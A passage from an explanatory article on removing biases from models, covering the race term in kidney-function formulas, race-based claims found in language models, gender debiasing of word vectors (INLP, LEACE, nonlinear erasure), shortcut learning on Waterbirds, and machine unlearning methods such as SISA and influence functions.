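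A new formula could not restore waiting time that patients had already lost, because the old results had determined dates in their hospital records. HCPLive (2026) reports that in 2023 the national transplant network told hospitals to find the affected patients and correct their waiting times. According to the American Kidney Fund, more than 21,000 people gained an average of just over a year and a half of waiting time. A study it describes associated the policy with about five more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients.

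### Why deleting the number was not enough

Some hospitals had already deleted the multiplier and kept the rest of the 2009 formula, which gives Black patients the estimate fitted to everyone else. For the 2021 version, CKD-EPI refitted the whole formula without race, using data on the same 8,254 people. In machine unlearning terms, the 2021 formula is a retrained reference, although the researchers left out one variable rather than anyone's records. The two corrections give different estimates (54 and 56 for the man in the example), so deleting the race term does not produce the same formula as fitting without race from the start.

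CKD-EPI compared the three versions on another 4,050 people with directly measured GFR, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error in GFR.

| Formula | Black participants | Other participants | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

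Refitting roughly halved the error that deletion caused for Black participants, but it made the estimates worse for everyone else. The gap between the groups did not change and was still more than twice as large as with the multiplier. This is to be expected if the groups in the data differ in creatinine for reasons that the formula leaves out. A formula that ignores race treats two people with the same blood test alike, but it can't also be equally accurate for both groups. With every version, at least 85 per cent of the estimates in each group were still within 30 per cent of the measured value.

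For Black patients the error also changed direction, from making kidneys look healthier than they were to making them look worse. That can lead to earlier treatment, but also to a mistaken diagnosis or too low a dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that deleting the race term, with no other change, would have put 981,038 more Black adults in the range for chronic kidney disease, raising the share from 5.8 to 10.4 per cent.

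Removing the race multiplier looks better among people who are already ill. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* examined Black patients with a measured GFR between 15 and 45. Their measured GFR averaged 31.8, while the estimate averaged 34.9 with the multiplier and 30.1 without it. The Black participants in CKD-EPI's comparison were much healthier, with an average GFR of 84. The results from sicker patients are probably the better guide for decisions about transplants.

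Refitting also changed the age term from 0.993 to 0.9938 for each year of life, which accounts for most of the rise from 54 to 56 in the example. The Black participants in the original data were about 53 years old on average, and the others about 44. The term probably changed because, without race in the formula, age could explain a little of the difference that race used to explain. Age became a weak proxy for race, meaning a feature that carries information about another. The effect here is small and raises the estimates of older people of every race, but a model with thousands of inputs could have many more proxies.

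Most European laboratories have chosen differently. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, their federation still supports the 2009 formula but without the multiplier for Black patients, who make up a smaller share of the population there. This version is more accurate than the 2021 formula for patients who are not Black.

The federation also recommends wider use of cystatin C, another substance in the blood that reflects kidney function and depends less on diet than creatinine does. CKD-EPI found that a formula using both substances, without race, was more accurate than the 2021 creatinine formula and had a smaller gap between the groups. Race had been a proxy for something unmeasured about the patient, and adding a second measurement reduced the gap more than any way of removing race did.

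### The old rule in language models

Decades of textbooks, articles and websites still explain the old formula, and language models learn from them. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Two doctors checked the 45 answers from each model for discredited claims about race.

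All four models made such claims. When asked only how to calculate estimated GFR, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended using race, and sometimes justified this with the claim about muscle. For lung capacity, the models brought up race only when the question mentioned a Black patient. All four gave false information about racial differences in skin thickness but correctly denied that white people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have corrected the most notorious claims. They tested the models from May to August 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

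Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured how strongly the kidney rule affected three slightly later models. They invented 20,000 patients with random ages, creatinine levels, sexes and races (Black or white), and asked each model to estimate every patient's GFR. They then fitted an equation of the same form as the 2009 formula to the answers. The multiplier for Black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4, almost exactly the 2009 value. It was 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, higher than in either of the old formulas, and only 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't show how the newest models behave. Gemini's low figure also doesn't show whether the association was gone from the model or was still there but didn't affect these answers.

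Han and colleagues calculated the 1.153 from thousands of GPT-4's answers, and no single weight in the model holds it, just as no single weight links "nurse" with "she". GPT-4 does not seem to have been using the formula, because its estimates averaged 112, while the 2009 formula would have given an average of 97 for the same patients. The model had apparently learned a general tendency to give higher estimates for Black patients, possibly from the formula, the claim about muscle or worked examples. Editing a single stored fact might therefore leave much of the tendency in place.

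*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret, on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers found features that respond to mentions of a patient's race and set them to zero. But these features respond to race in general, not to the kidney rule, so switching them off is closer to removing information about the patient's race than to removing the rule.

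Training a new model without the old rule would be difficult too, and perhaps unwise. Articles that explain why doctors abandoned the multiplier also state it, so a filter that caught every mention would remove those explanations as well. A model also needs to know the old rule to interpret a Black patient's laboratory results from 2015. Doctors want a model that knows the rule but doesn't apply it.

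### Tests of newer models

Tests of later models give mixed results. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models the same descriptions of patients in pain, changing only race and sex, which were either stated or implied by a name. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are cheaper and less capable than the strongest models. An earlier study using many of the same cases had found differences in how GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients. In Young and Matthews's main comparison, none of the 1,386 differences between a white male patient and other patients remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

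That is good evidence about ratings of pain, where any differences were less than one point on a ten-point scale. It is weaker for opioid prescriptions, because the first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race. The white male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of answers, depending on the model and its settings. But the study tested treatment decisions, and a model that treats patients equally might still repeat a false claim about skin or kidneys when asked.

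Other tests did find racial assumptions. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 descriptions of patients with 18 conditions, then compared the patients' races with American health statistics. Both models tended to include too many Black patients. o3-mini misrepresented at least one racial group by more than 20 per cent for 14 of the conditions, and DeepSeek-R1 did so for 16. Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, describes a test in which a researcher asked GPT-5, Claude and Gemini about medical images without providing the images. In 18 per cent of cases the models invented a diagnosis based on assumptions about the patient's demographic group.

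Models also repeat outdated advice on other medical topics. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, tested eight models on questions that included 512 where the medical consensus had changed, and found that all eight relied on outdated knowledge. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models, including GPT-5, know recent guidelines less well than older ones, perhaps because other texts have had longer to cite the older ones. If so, models' knowledge of the 2021 kidney formula should improve with time, since people have now been writing about it for five years.

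A user can also put the new guideline in the prompt, which is a form of outweighing. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,709 revised recommendations and 14 models. The models recognised revisions more often than they fully applied them, and the gap was 20 percentage points even in the strongest model. The small model Qwen3-4B recognised the revision in 90.8 per cent of its answers but fully applied it in 58.5 per cent. Telling it to prioritise the new evidence reduced outdated advice but did not significantly increase how often it fully applied the revision.

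A simpler solution for kidney function is to have the language model send the patient's age, sex and creatinine level to an ordinary calculator that uses the 2021 formula. This reliably suppresses any tendency to guess higher kidney function for Black patients, as long as the model uses the calculator. But the tendency could still affect the model's advice whenever it judged a patient's kidneys without doing the calculation.

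## Gender in word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word in a language program. Gender associations in word vectors seemed harder to remove than the kidney formula's single multiplier, but easier than associations scattered across a language model's weights. In 2016 researchers found that much of the difference between "he" words and "she" words lies along one direction, which is easy to calculate and subtract. Subtracting it removed much less of the association than they had hoped.

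Language models have replaced these vectors for most purposes, but they also represent words as vectors at every layer. The methods and problems in this section therefore apply to them too.

### Subtracting a gender direction

Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. To compute the dot product of two vectors, a program multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. For vectors of length 1, the dot product ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher value means the words are more alike. Differences between vectors can also capture relationships. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

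Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that vectors trained on Google News articles had picked up gender stereotypes. The arithmetic that gives "queen" as the female counterpart of "king" also gave "homemaker" as the female counterpart of "computer programmer". The researchers generated 150 analogies based on "she" and "he" and had ten people rate each one. At least half the raters saw a gender stereotype in 29 of the analogies, such as "she" is to "nurse" as "he" is to "surgeon".

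These associations come from all the contexts in which a word appears, not from simple counts of neighbouring words. The phrase "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", because writers tend to leave out what readers already assume. Counting only such phrases would suggest that nurses are usually men, but the vector for "nurse" still ends up nearer to "woman".

To find the gender direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector from the other in each. The ten differences are not parallel, partly because some of the words have other uses, as in "man the station". But one direction accounts for most of the variation among them. The researchers scaled it to length 1 and called it g. They defined the gender bias of a word with vector v as v·g, its dot product with g. To remove this bias, they replaced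 v with

v − (v·g)g

Suppose vectors had only two entries, g = (0.6, 0.8) pointed towards "she", and "nurse" were at (1, 0). The bias of "nurse" is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48) from "nurse" leaves (0.64, −0.48). The new vector's dot product with g is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0. The method then stretches the vector back to length 1, which gives (0.8, −0.6).

The method removes the gender association only from words that have no gender by definition, so it changes "nurse" but not "queen". A second step adjusts pairs such as "he" and "she" so that every neutral word is equally similar to both. The bias of "nurse" is then zero by the researchers' own measure.

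### Why the neighbours stay in place

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that this measure was too narrow. After the subtraction, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They tested the Google News vectors and a second set made with a 2018 method by Zhao and colleagues, which trains vectors from scratch, pushes gender information into the last entry of each vector, and then drops that entry.

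In one test, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most female-biased words and the 500 most male-biased, as measured before debiasing, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. A standard algorithm then sorted the 1,000 words into two clusters without gender labels. In the other test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and used it to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be about 50 per cent accurate in both tests.

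| Vectors | Clusters matching gender, before and after | Classifier accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Google News, direction subtracted | 99.9% and 92.5% | 98.25% and 88.88% |
| Trained from scratch, last entry dropped | 100% and 85.6% | 98.65% and 96.53% |

The similarity of two words is the product of their gender biases plus whatever they share in all the other directions, and subtracting the gender direction removes only the first part. If "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a bias of 0.3 and their similarity is 0.5, the subtraction takes away 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and stretching the vectors back to length 1 brings the result to about 0.45. If "captain" has a bias of −0.3 and a similarity of 0.1 to "nurse", that similarity rises to about 0.21, so "nurse" is still much closer to "receptionist" than to "captain". Real occupation words usually change less than this, because their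 average bias in the Google News vectors was only 0.08 in either direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such links, which they called indirect bias, and their method weakened some of them. Before they applied it, "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress" were among the five occupations that leaned most towards "softball" rather than "football". Afterwards all three dropped off the list, but "bookkeeper" was still on it.

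Gonen and Goldberg are concerned that a program that learns from past hiring decisions could favour men by picking up on words that tend to go with other male-associated words, even if it never uses "he" or "she". But their tests count some harmless knowledge as bias. The most female words in their lists include "breastfeeding" and "bra", and the most male include "rookie" and "training camp". Any useful set of vectors would separate words for clothing from words for sport. A score of 92.5 per cent therefore shows that the old grouping survived, but it doesn't measure how much of that grouping was prejudice.

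Training new vectors from scratch did not solve the problem, because the text still contained all the sentences that put "nurse" near "receptionist".

### Removing everything a linear classifier can find

One response was to stop choosing the direction by hand. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let classifiers find the directions, in a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

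1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. It gives each entry a weight, adds up the weighted entries and compares the total with a threshold.
2. Treat the weights as a direction and subtract it from every vector, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with g. This classifier is now useless.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the changed vectors, subtract its direction too, and continue until no new classifier does better than chance.

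After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of removal on a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy in separating male and female words fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, and the two groups no longer formed separate clusters. Ten rounds lowered the accuracy to 54.4 per cent, whereas subtracting ten directions from hand-picked pairs such as "she" and "he" left it at 80.7 per cent.

But a small neural network, which can combine entries in nonlinear ways, still recovered gender with 85 per cent accuracy. The type of classifier Gonen and Goldberg used is also nonlinear, yet it did no better than chance. Anyone who repeated only their test would have concluded that the information was gone.

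Each round of INLP also removes a direction that may carry other information. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one well-chosen projection protects about as well against linear classifiers as INLP's 35 rounds, and disturbs the other words less. This projection removes the direction between the average vector of the male words and that of the female words.

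*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the average vector is the same for women and men, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at telling the groups apart. A constant guess ignores the vector and gives everyone the same answer. A linear classifier's average score for each group is the score it would give that group's average vector, so equal average vectors mean equal average scores. The penalties used to train classifiers are convex, which means that replacing a spread of scores with their average never increases the average penalty. Giving everyone that one average score is therefore at least as good as using the classifier. The converse is also true, so if a method leaves the averages different, some linear classifier can beat a constant guess.

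LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. For a vector x it computes

x − W⁻¹PW(x − m)

Here m is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, which is called whitening. P keeps only the part of the rescaled vector along the line between the two group averages, and W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the difference between the averages in one step. For an attribute with two values, this removes only one direction.

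The guarantee covers only the average training penalty of linear classifiers, not how often they are right. Suppose half of a group are women and each person's vector is a single number, which is −1 or 1 equally often for women and always 0 for men. Both averages are 0, so LEACE would change nothing, and a linear classifier trained in the usual way would give everyone the same answer. But the nonlinear rule "a woman if the number is not 0" is always right, and even the linear rule "a woman if the number is above 0.5" is right 75 per cent of the time. The averages may also differ a little in new data, because LEACE makes them exactly equal only in the data used to fit it.

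Both methods work on vectors from a trained language model without changing its weights. For the model, this is suppression, because anyone who skips the projection gets the original vectors. But a classifier that receives only the projected vectors cannot recover what the projection removed.

### Guessing occupations from biographies

These methods matter most when a program makes decisions about people. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced what became the standard test, in which a classifier predicts a person's occupation from a short online biography. The classifier correctly identified occupations at different rates for men and women, and the differences followed the existing gender balance of each occupation. Deleting names and pronouns from the biographies did not eliminate the differences, because other words acted as proxies for gender.

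Later researchers summarise these differences in one figure. For each of 28 occupations, they subtract the share of men the classifier recognises from the share of women it recognises. If it recognises 80 per cent of female surgeons and 90 per cent of male surgeons, the gap for surgeons is 0.10 in favour of men. They then square the 28 gaps, average the squares and take the square root.

The table shows results for vectors from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The starting figures differ slightly because the two groups of researchers trained separate classifiers.

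| Method | Accuracy on occupation, before and after | Gender gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 80.9% and 75.2% | 0.184 and 0.095 |
| LEACE, original classifier kept | 79.3% and 77.3% | 0.198 and 0.084 |
| LEACE, classifier retrained | 79.3% and 78.1% | 0.198 and 0.158 |

LEACE reduced accuracy less than INLP, which used 300 classifiers on vectors with 768 entries. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained the occupation classifier on the projected vectors, most of the gender gap returned. This is surprising at first, since the retrained classifier was linear and linear classifiers could not predict gender from the projected vectors.

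A likely explanation is that LEACE hides gender only across the whole set of biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned that a classifier trained only on nurses might still tell the men from the women, so in their biography experiment they trained each INLP classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation. That may be why their gap stayed small even though they retrained the occupation classifier.

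### Hidden from one classifier, visible to the next

Linear methods leave nonlinear traces, so an obvious alternative is adversarial training with a nonlinear adversary. One network turns a text into a vector for some task, while the adversary, a second network, tries to predict the protected attribute from that vector. Training rewards the first network for doing the task well and for making the adversary fail.

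Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested adversarial removal on tweets. In one task, they trained a network to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative while hiding the writer's race, as inferred from dialect and location. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49 per cent, no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary, on the same data. It reached 56 per cent, and 59.7 per cent on new tweets.

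The same happened with other attributes when the task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. Newly trained classifiers identified race with 63.1 per cent accuracy, gender with 58.5 and age group with 57.3, compared with 71.5, 60.1 and 59.4 without adversarial training. The training had therefore hidden very little about gender and age. The adversary had failed because the first network kept adapting to it, but that network did not adapt to the new classifiers. Stronger adversaries helped, but none removed the information completely.

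Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods against several nonlinear classifiers. Even after the best of these methods was applied, the classifiers predicted gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points better than chance, depending on the dataset and on whether the language model had been trained further for the task. Their own method, Obliviator, gradually reduces a statistical measure of dependence that also picks up nonlinear relationships. After many rounds, it brought the classifiers close to chance.

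*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a simpler design. One network compresses the original vector into a new one, and a second is trained to rebuild the original from the new vector plus a label giving the person's gender. Because the label supplies gender, the new vector doesn't have to contain it, and a penalty applies if it does. On the biographies, with BERT vectors, classifiers could then guess gender correctly only about 56 per cent of the time, close to chance, while accuracy on occupation was about 74 per cent. At the same level of protection, Obliviator's accuracy on occupation was 56 per cent, or 61 per cent when it had the occupation labels.

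This is a large improvement in a short time. Saillenfest and Lemberger still called the general problem largely open in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025). But the new results depend on which classifiers the researchers tried, and Elazar and Goldberg's experiment shows how much that choice can matter. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide an attribute from every possible classifier without damaging the vectors, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the attribute could be encoded like an encrypted message, and an eraser would have no practical way to find it.

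Simai and colleagues prove that their method erases gender completely and keeps everything else if the rebuilding is perfect and the new vector is independent of gender. Training does not guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the text, but in biographies gender and occupation are related.

### When gender predicts the job

Ravfogel and colleagues tested how INLP affects accuracy when dialect is correlated with sentiment. They had a classifier predict whether tweets in African-American English and standard American English were positive or negative. When each dialect made up half of the positive tweets, INLP lowered accuracy only from 76 to 75 per cent. When 80 per cent of the positive tweets were in African-American English and 80 per cent of the negative ones were in standard English, accuracy fell from 84 to 67 per cent. The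 gap between the groups also shrank much more in the second case, from 0.45 to 0.15. Part of the lost accuracy had come from using dialect as a shortcut, which INLP was meant to prevent.

Some of the lost accuracy is unavoidable, however good the method. If a group has 900 female nurses, 100 female surgeons, 100 male nurses and 900 male surgeons, a perfect classifier would label 90 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men as nurses. But if the vectors contain no information about gender, any classifier that uses them must label the same share of women and men as nurses. It would therefore make at least 800 mistakes among the 2,000 people, so its accuracy cannot exceed 60 per cent.

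*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a more general limit. After perfect erasure, a vector can keep at most as much information as the original would add for someone who already knew the person's gender. For an attribute with two values, reaching this limit means losing no more than one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, but the limit cannot always be reached. The information that survives may also be of little use. In the imaginary hospital, a vector could record only whether a person has the usual job for their gender. This is true of 90 per cent of both women and men, so it reveals nothing about gender. It also reveals nothing about the job unless the person's gender is known, in which case it reveals the job exactly.

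In practice the loss is often smaller. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender reduced occupation accuracy less with vectors from newer models, Llama and DeepSeek, than with BERT's. When their method had the occupation labels, the loss with DeepSeek was mild. They conclude that much of the trade-off comes from how a particular model mixes the two kinds of information, not from a necessary link between them. Real occupations are also less divided by gender than those in the imaginary hospital.

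He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show that hiding gender across a whole population can even create a new difference within each job. Suppose a classifier gives every nurse in the hospital a score of 1 and every surgeon 0. Within each job it treats women and men identically, but the average score is 0.9 for women and 0.1 for men. LEACE requires equal averages. One way to achieve them is to lower every woman's score by 0.4 and raise every man's by 0.4:

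| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Surgeons | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Among nurses, the score now predicts gender perfectly. Male nurses also look more like nurses than female nurses do, and a female nurse at 0.6 is hard to tell from a male surgeon at 0.4. He and colleagues prove that if gender and job are related, a linear score that still carries information about the job cannot have equal averages for women and men both overall and within each job. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) extends LEACE to protect the directions that predict the task, but He and colleagues show that the same limit applies to this version.

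The alternative equalises the averages only within each job. Someone who sees from the vector that a person is a nurse can still guess that she is probably a woman, but a linear classifier should learn nothing more about gender from it. This seems closer to what most people want from a fair classifier, as long as the occupation labels are trustworthy. If the labels were past hiring decisions that had favoured men, the method would leave the link between gender and those decisions in place.

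He and colleagues tested the idea on images instead of text. One experiment involved detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. LEACE appeared to have worked, because a classifier using the erased vectors predicted the tube less accurately than the diagnosis alone would allow. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was still detectable. The new method recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE, and kept the remaining leakage within a preset margin of LEACE's.

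## Backgrounds in an image classifier

Image classifiers often learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but have no real connection with it. Shortcuts are easier to study than gender associations, because researchers can decide how strong to make them, and nobody disputes that a good classifier would look at the object instead. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built what is now a standard example, a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. The classifier has to say whether each bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95 per cent of each kind appear on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) gives the counts:

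| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image network, and measured an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent, weighting each of the four groups by its share of the training data. In the worst group, accuracy was only 60.0 per cent. Yet the network classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had learned the exceptions but still linked each kind of bird to its usual background, much as a person can accept that Robin is a man and still expect nurses to be women. In Allport's terms, the bird in a new picture is new knowledge that often fails to reverse the judgment suggested by the background.

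### Retraining without the chosen pictures

Suppose the owner of this classifier wants to correct it by making it forget some of its training pictures. The surest way is to retrain from scratch without them, but every request then costs a full training run. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, devised a cheaper form of exact unlearning called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

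1. Split the data at random into separate parts, called shards, and train one model on each. The models exchange no information.
2. Within each shard, add the data in slices, and save the model's weights before adding each new slice.
3. To classify a new picture, let the models vote.
4. To forget a training picture, find its shard, go back to the weights saved before its slice came in, and retrain from there without it. The other models never saw the picture, so they can stay as they are.

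With 20 shards, forgetting one picture means retraining on at most a twentieth of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards of 50 slices each. SISA handled 8 deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast. The share of pictures with the right label among the model's top five guesses also fell by 19.45 points, because each model was trained on too few examples. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop to about 2 points, but the guarantee doesn't cover what that earlier model had learned.

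SISA suits scattered requests from individuals. According to Bourtoule and colleagues, sharding saves time only when the number of deletions is less than three times the number of shards, or 60 here. If the owner of the bird classifier deleted 100 pictures at random, each shard would have about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95 to the power 100) of losing no pictures, so nearly every model would need some retraining. Voting would not help much with the shortcut either, because each shard would hold about 53 waterbirds on water and 3 on land, and all 20 models would probably learn the shortcut and make the same mistakes.

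### Deleting pictures and deleting a pattern

Even exact unlearning doesn't guarantee that the model will behave differently. Of the 1,113 waterbirds in the training set, 1,057, or 95.0 per cent, are on water. If the owner deletes 100 of those, 957 of the remaining 1,013 are on water, or 94.5 per cent. The retrained model would learn the shortcut again from the remaining pictures. To reduce the share to half, the owner would have to delete 1,001 of the pictures on water, about nine in ten of the waterbirds.

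Even that would leave the background informative, because most landbirds would still be on land. Waterbirds would appear in 56 of the 240 pictures with water (23 per cent) but only 56 of the 3,554 pictures of land (1.6 per cent), so a classifier could still gain something by checking for water. If the owner made all four groups the same size by deletion alone, only 224 of the 4,795 training pictures would remain.

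Deleting pictures until the groups are equal can work well, even when few birds remain. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that ordinary training on Waterbirds reached 74.9 per cent accuracy in the worst group, while training on a random subset with equal groups reached 89.1 per cent. Sagawa and colleagues, who used different settings, got only 60.0 per cent from ordinary training. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helps to explain why so few birds were enough. The benefit came from the balance, which the owner could also get by adding pictures. When Kirichenko and colleagues generated a version of Waterbirds with the backgrounds evenly mixed, ordinary training reached 91.9 per cent.

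*Efficient Attribute Unlearning* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains why removing an attribute is a different problem from removing records. Training pictures are separate items, so a program can delete one and leave the rest. An attribute such as a background is mixed in with everything else a picture shows. Deleting every picture of a waterbird on water would remove their water backgrounds, but also 95 per cent of the examples a model could use to learn what waterbirds look like. The remaining 56 would all show waterbirds on land, so a model would learn the opposite shortcut from them.

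Deleting records removes a pattern when the pattern occurs only in records that the model can do without. Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, created such a case by adding a small red patch to half the training pictures of birds in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their forget set was the birds with patches, and the other half remained to teach the model what a bird looks like. They knew which pictures to delete because they had added the patches themselves, whereas sentences about nurses have no such mark to show which ones to delete.

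### When the needed data is missing or deleted

Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, point out that unlearning can only remove the influence of data, so it cannot correct a bias caused by a shortage of data. If a face recognition system was trained on few images of dark-skinned people, making it forget some of the images of light-skinned people will not make it better at telling dark-skinned people apart.

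Kirichenko and colleagues tested an extreme case of this shortage, using a version of Waterbirds in which every training picture had the matching background. Accuracy in the worst group was 38.4 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent when 5 per cent of the pictures had the wrong background. No choice of forget set could repair the model trained only on matching backgrounds, because no subset of its data contains a mismatched picture. The owner would have to find or make at least a few pictures of waterbirds on land.

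The same comparison suggests that deletion can make a prejudice worse. The original training set has only 240 atypical pictures, and without them it would be much like the set that produced 38.4 per cent. Kirichenko and colleagues generated their datasets separately, so this was not a deletion experiment. But if the people who supplied the 240 pictures asked a company to delete them, exact unlearning would fully satisfy the request and leave a classifier that relied more on backgrounds. When a system judges people, members of a small group may have good reason to distrust it and ask for deletion more often than others. The system would then get worse at judging the members whose data remained.

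SISA could add to this problem. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) notes that unlearning methods work better when the operator knows in advance how likely each group is to request deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues describe a version of SISA that uses such forecasts to divide the data into shards. An operator who expected many requests from one group could save time by putting that group's records in a few shards. Those records would then influence only a few of the models that vote, even if nobody asked to delete them. This risk is inferred from the design and has not been measured.

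Approximate methods can also introduce errors. Marino and colleagues cite earlier studies in which deleting particular records this way increased bias, and *Debiasing Machine Unlearning with Counterfactual Examples* (2024) proposes a way to reduce the bias that unlearning introduces. An owner who deletes records therefore needs to check accuracy for each group afterwards, since accuracy in a group as small as 56 pictures can change a lot with little effect on the average.

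### Estimating what each example contributed

Approximate unlearning often starts from an influence function, a formula that estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Let θ stand for the model's weights, g for the slope of the loss (the training error) on the example to be forgotten, and H for the curvature of the total loss over all the training data. The estimate of the weights without that example is

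θ + H⁻¹g

For example, suppose a model has a single weight that should be as close as possible to the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss for each number is half the squared distance. Training sets the weight to their average, 4. To estimate the weight without the 10, the formula divides the slope of that number's loss, 4 − 10 = −6, by the total curvature, which is 1 for each of the five numbers, and adds the result to the current weight. This gives 4 − 6/5 = 2.8, while retraining on the other four numbers gives 2.5. The formula accounts for most of the change without retraining, and its error shrinks as the dataset grows. The estimate is less accurate in a deep network, where the loss has many local minima, and methods for certified unlearning add random noise to mask what is left of the deleted data.

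Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, use this idea to target a bias rather than a particular record. Their method has three steps. The first measures the bias with pairs of examples that differ in one attribute, such as the same handwritten digit in two colours. The measured bias is the average difference between the model's predictions for the two members of a pair, from 0 for no difference to 1. The second step estimates how much each training example contributed to that number. If B is the measured bias, giving an example slightly more weight changes B at the rate

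−∇B · H⁻¹g

where ∇B is the slope of B with respect to the weights. Examples with a high positive value made the model more biased. In a test with coloured digits, these were the digits in their usual colours, and the examples that reduced the bias were the exceptions.

The third step changes the model, either by subtracting the estimated influence of the most harmful examples or by replacing each with the influence of a matching exception. Both methods need the original training data, which may be huge or unavailable, so Chen and colleagues also offer a version that uses only new pairs. For each pair, it adds H⁻¹(g − g′) to the weights, where g and g′ are the slopes for the typical member and the exception. On the coloured digits, this version was nearly as accurate as the other two and took 0.06 seconds instead of 37 to 40.

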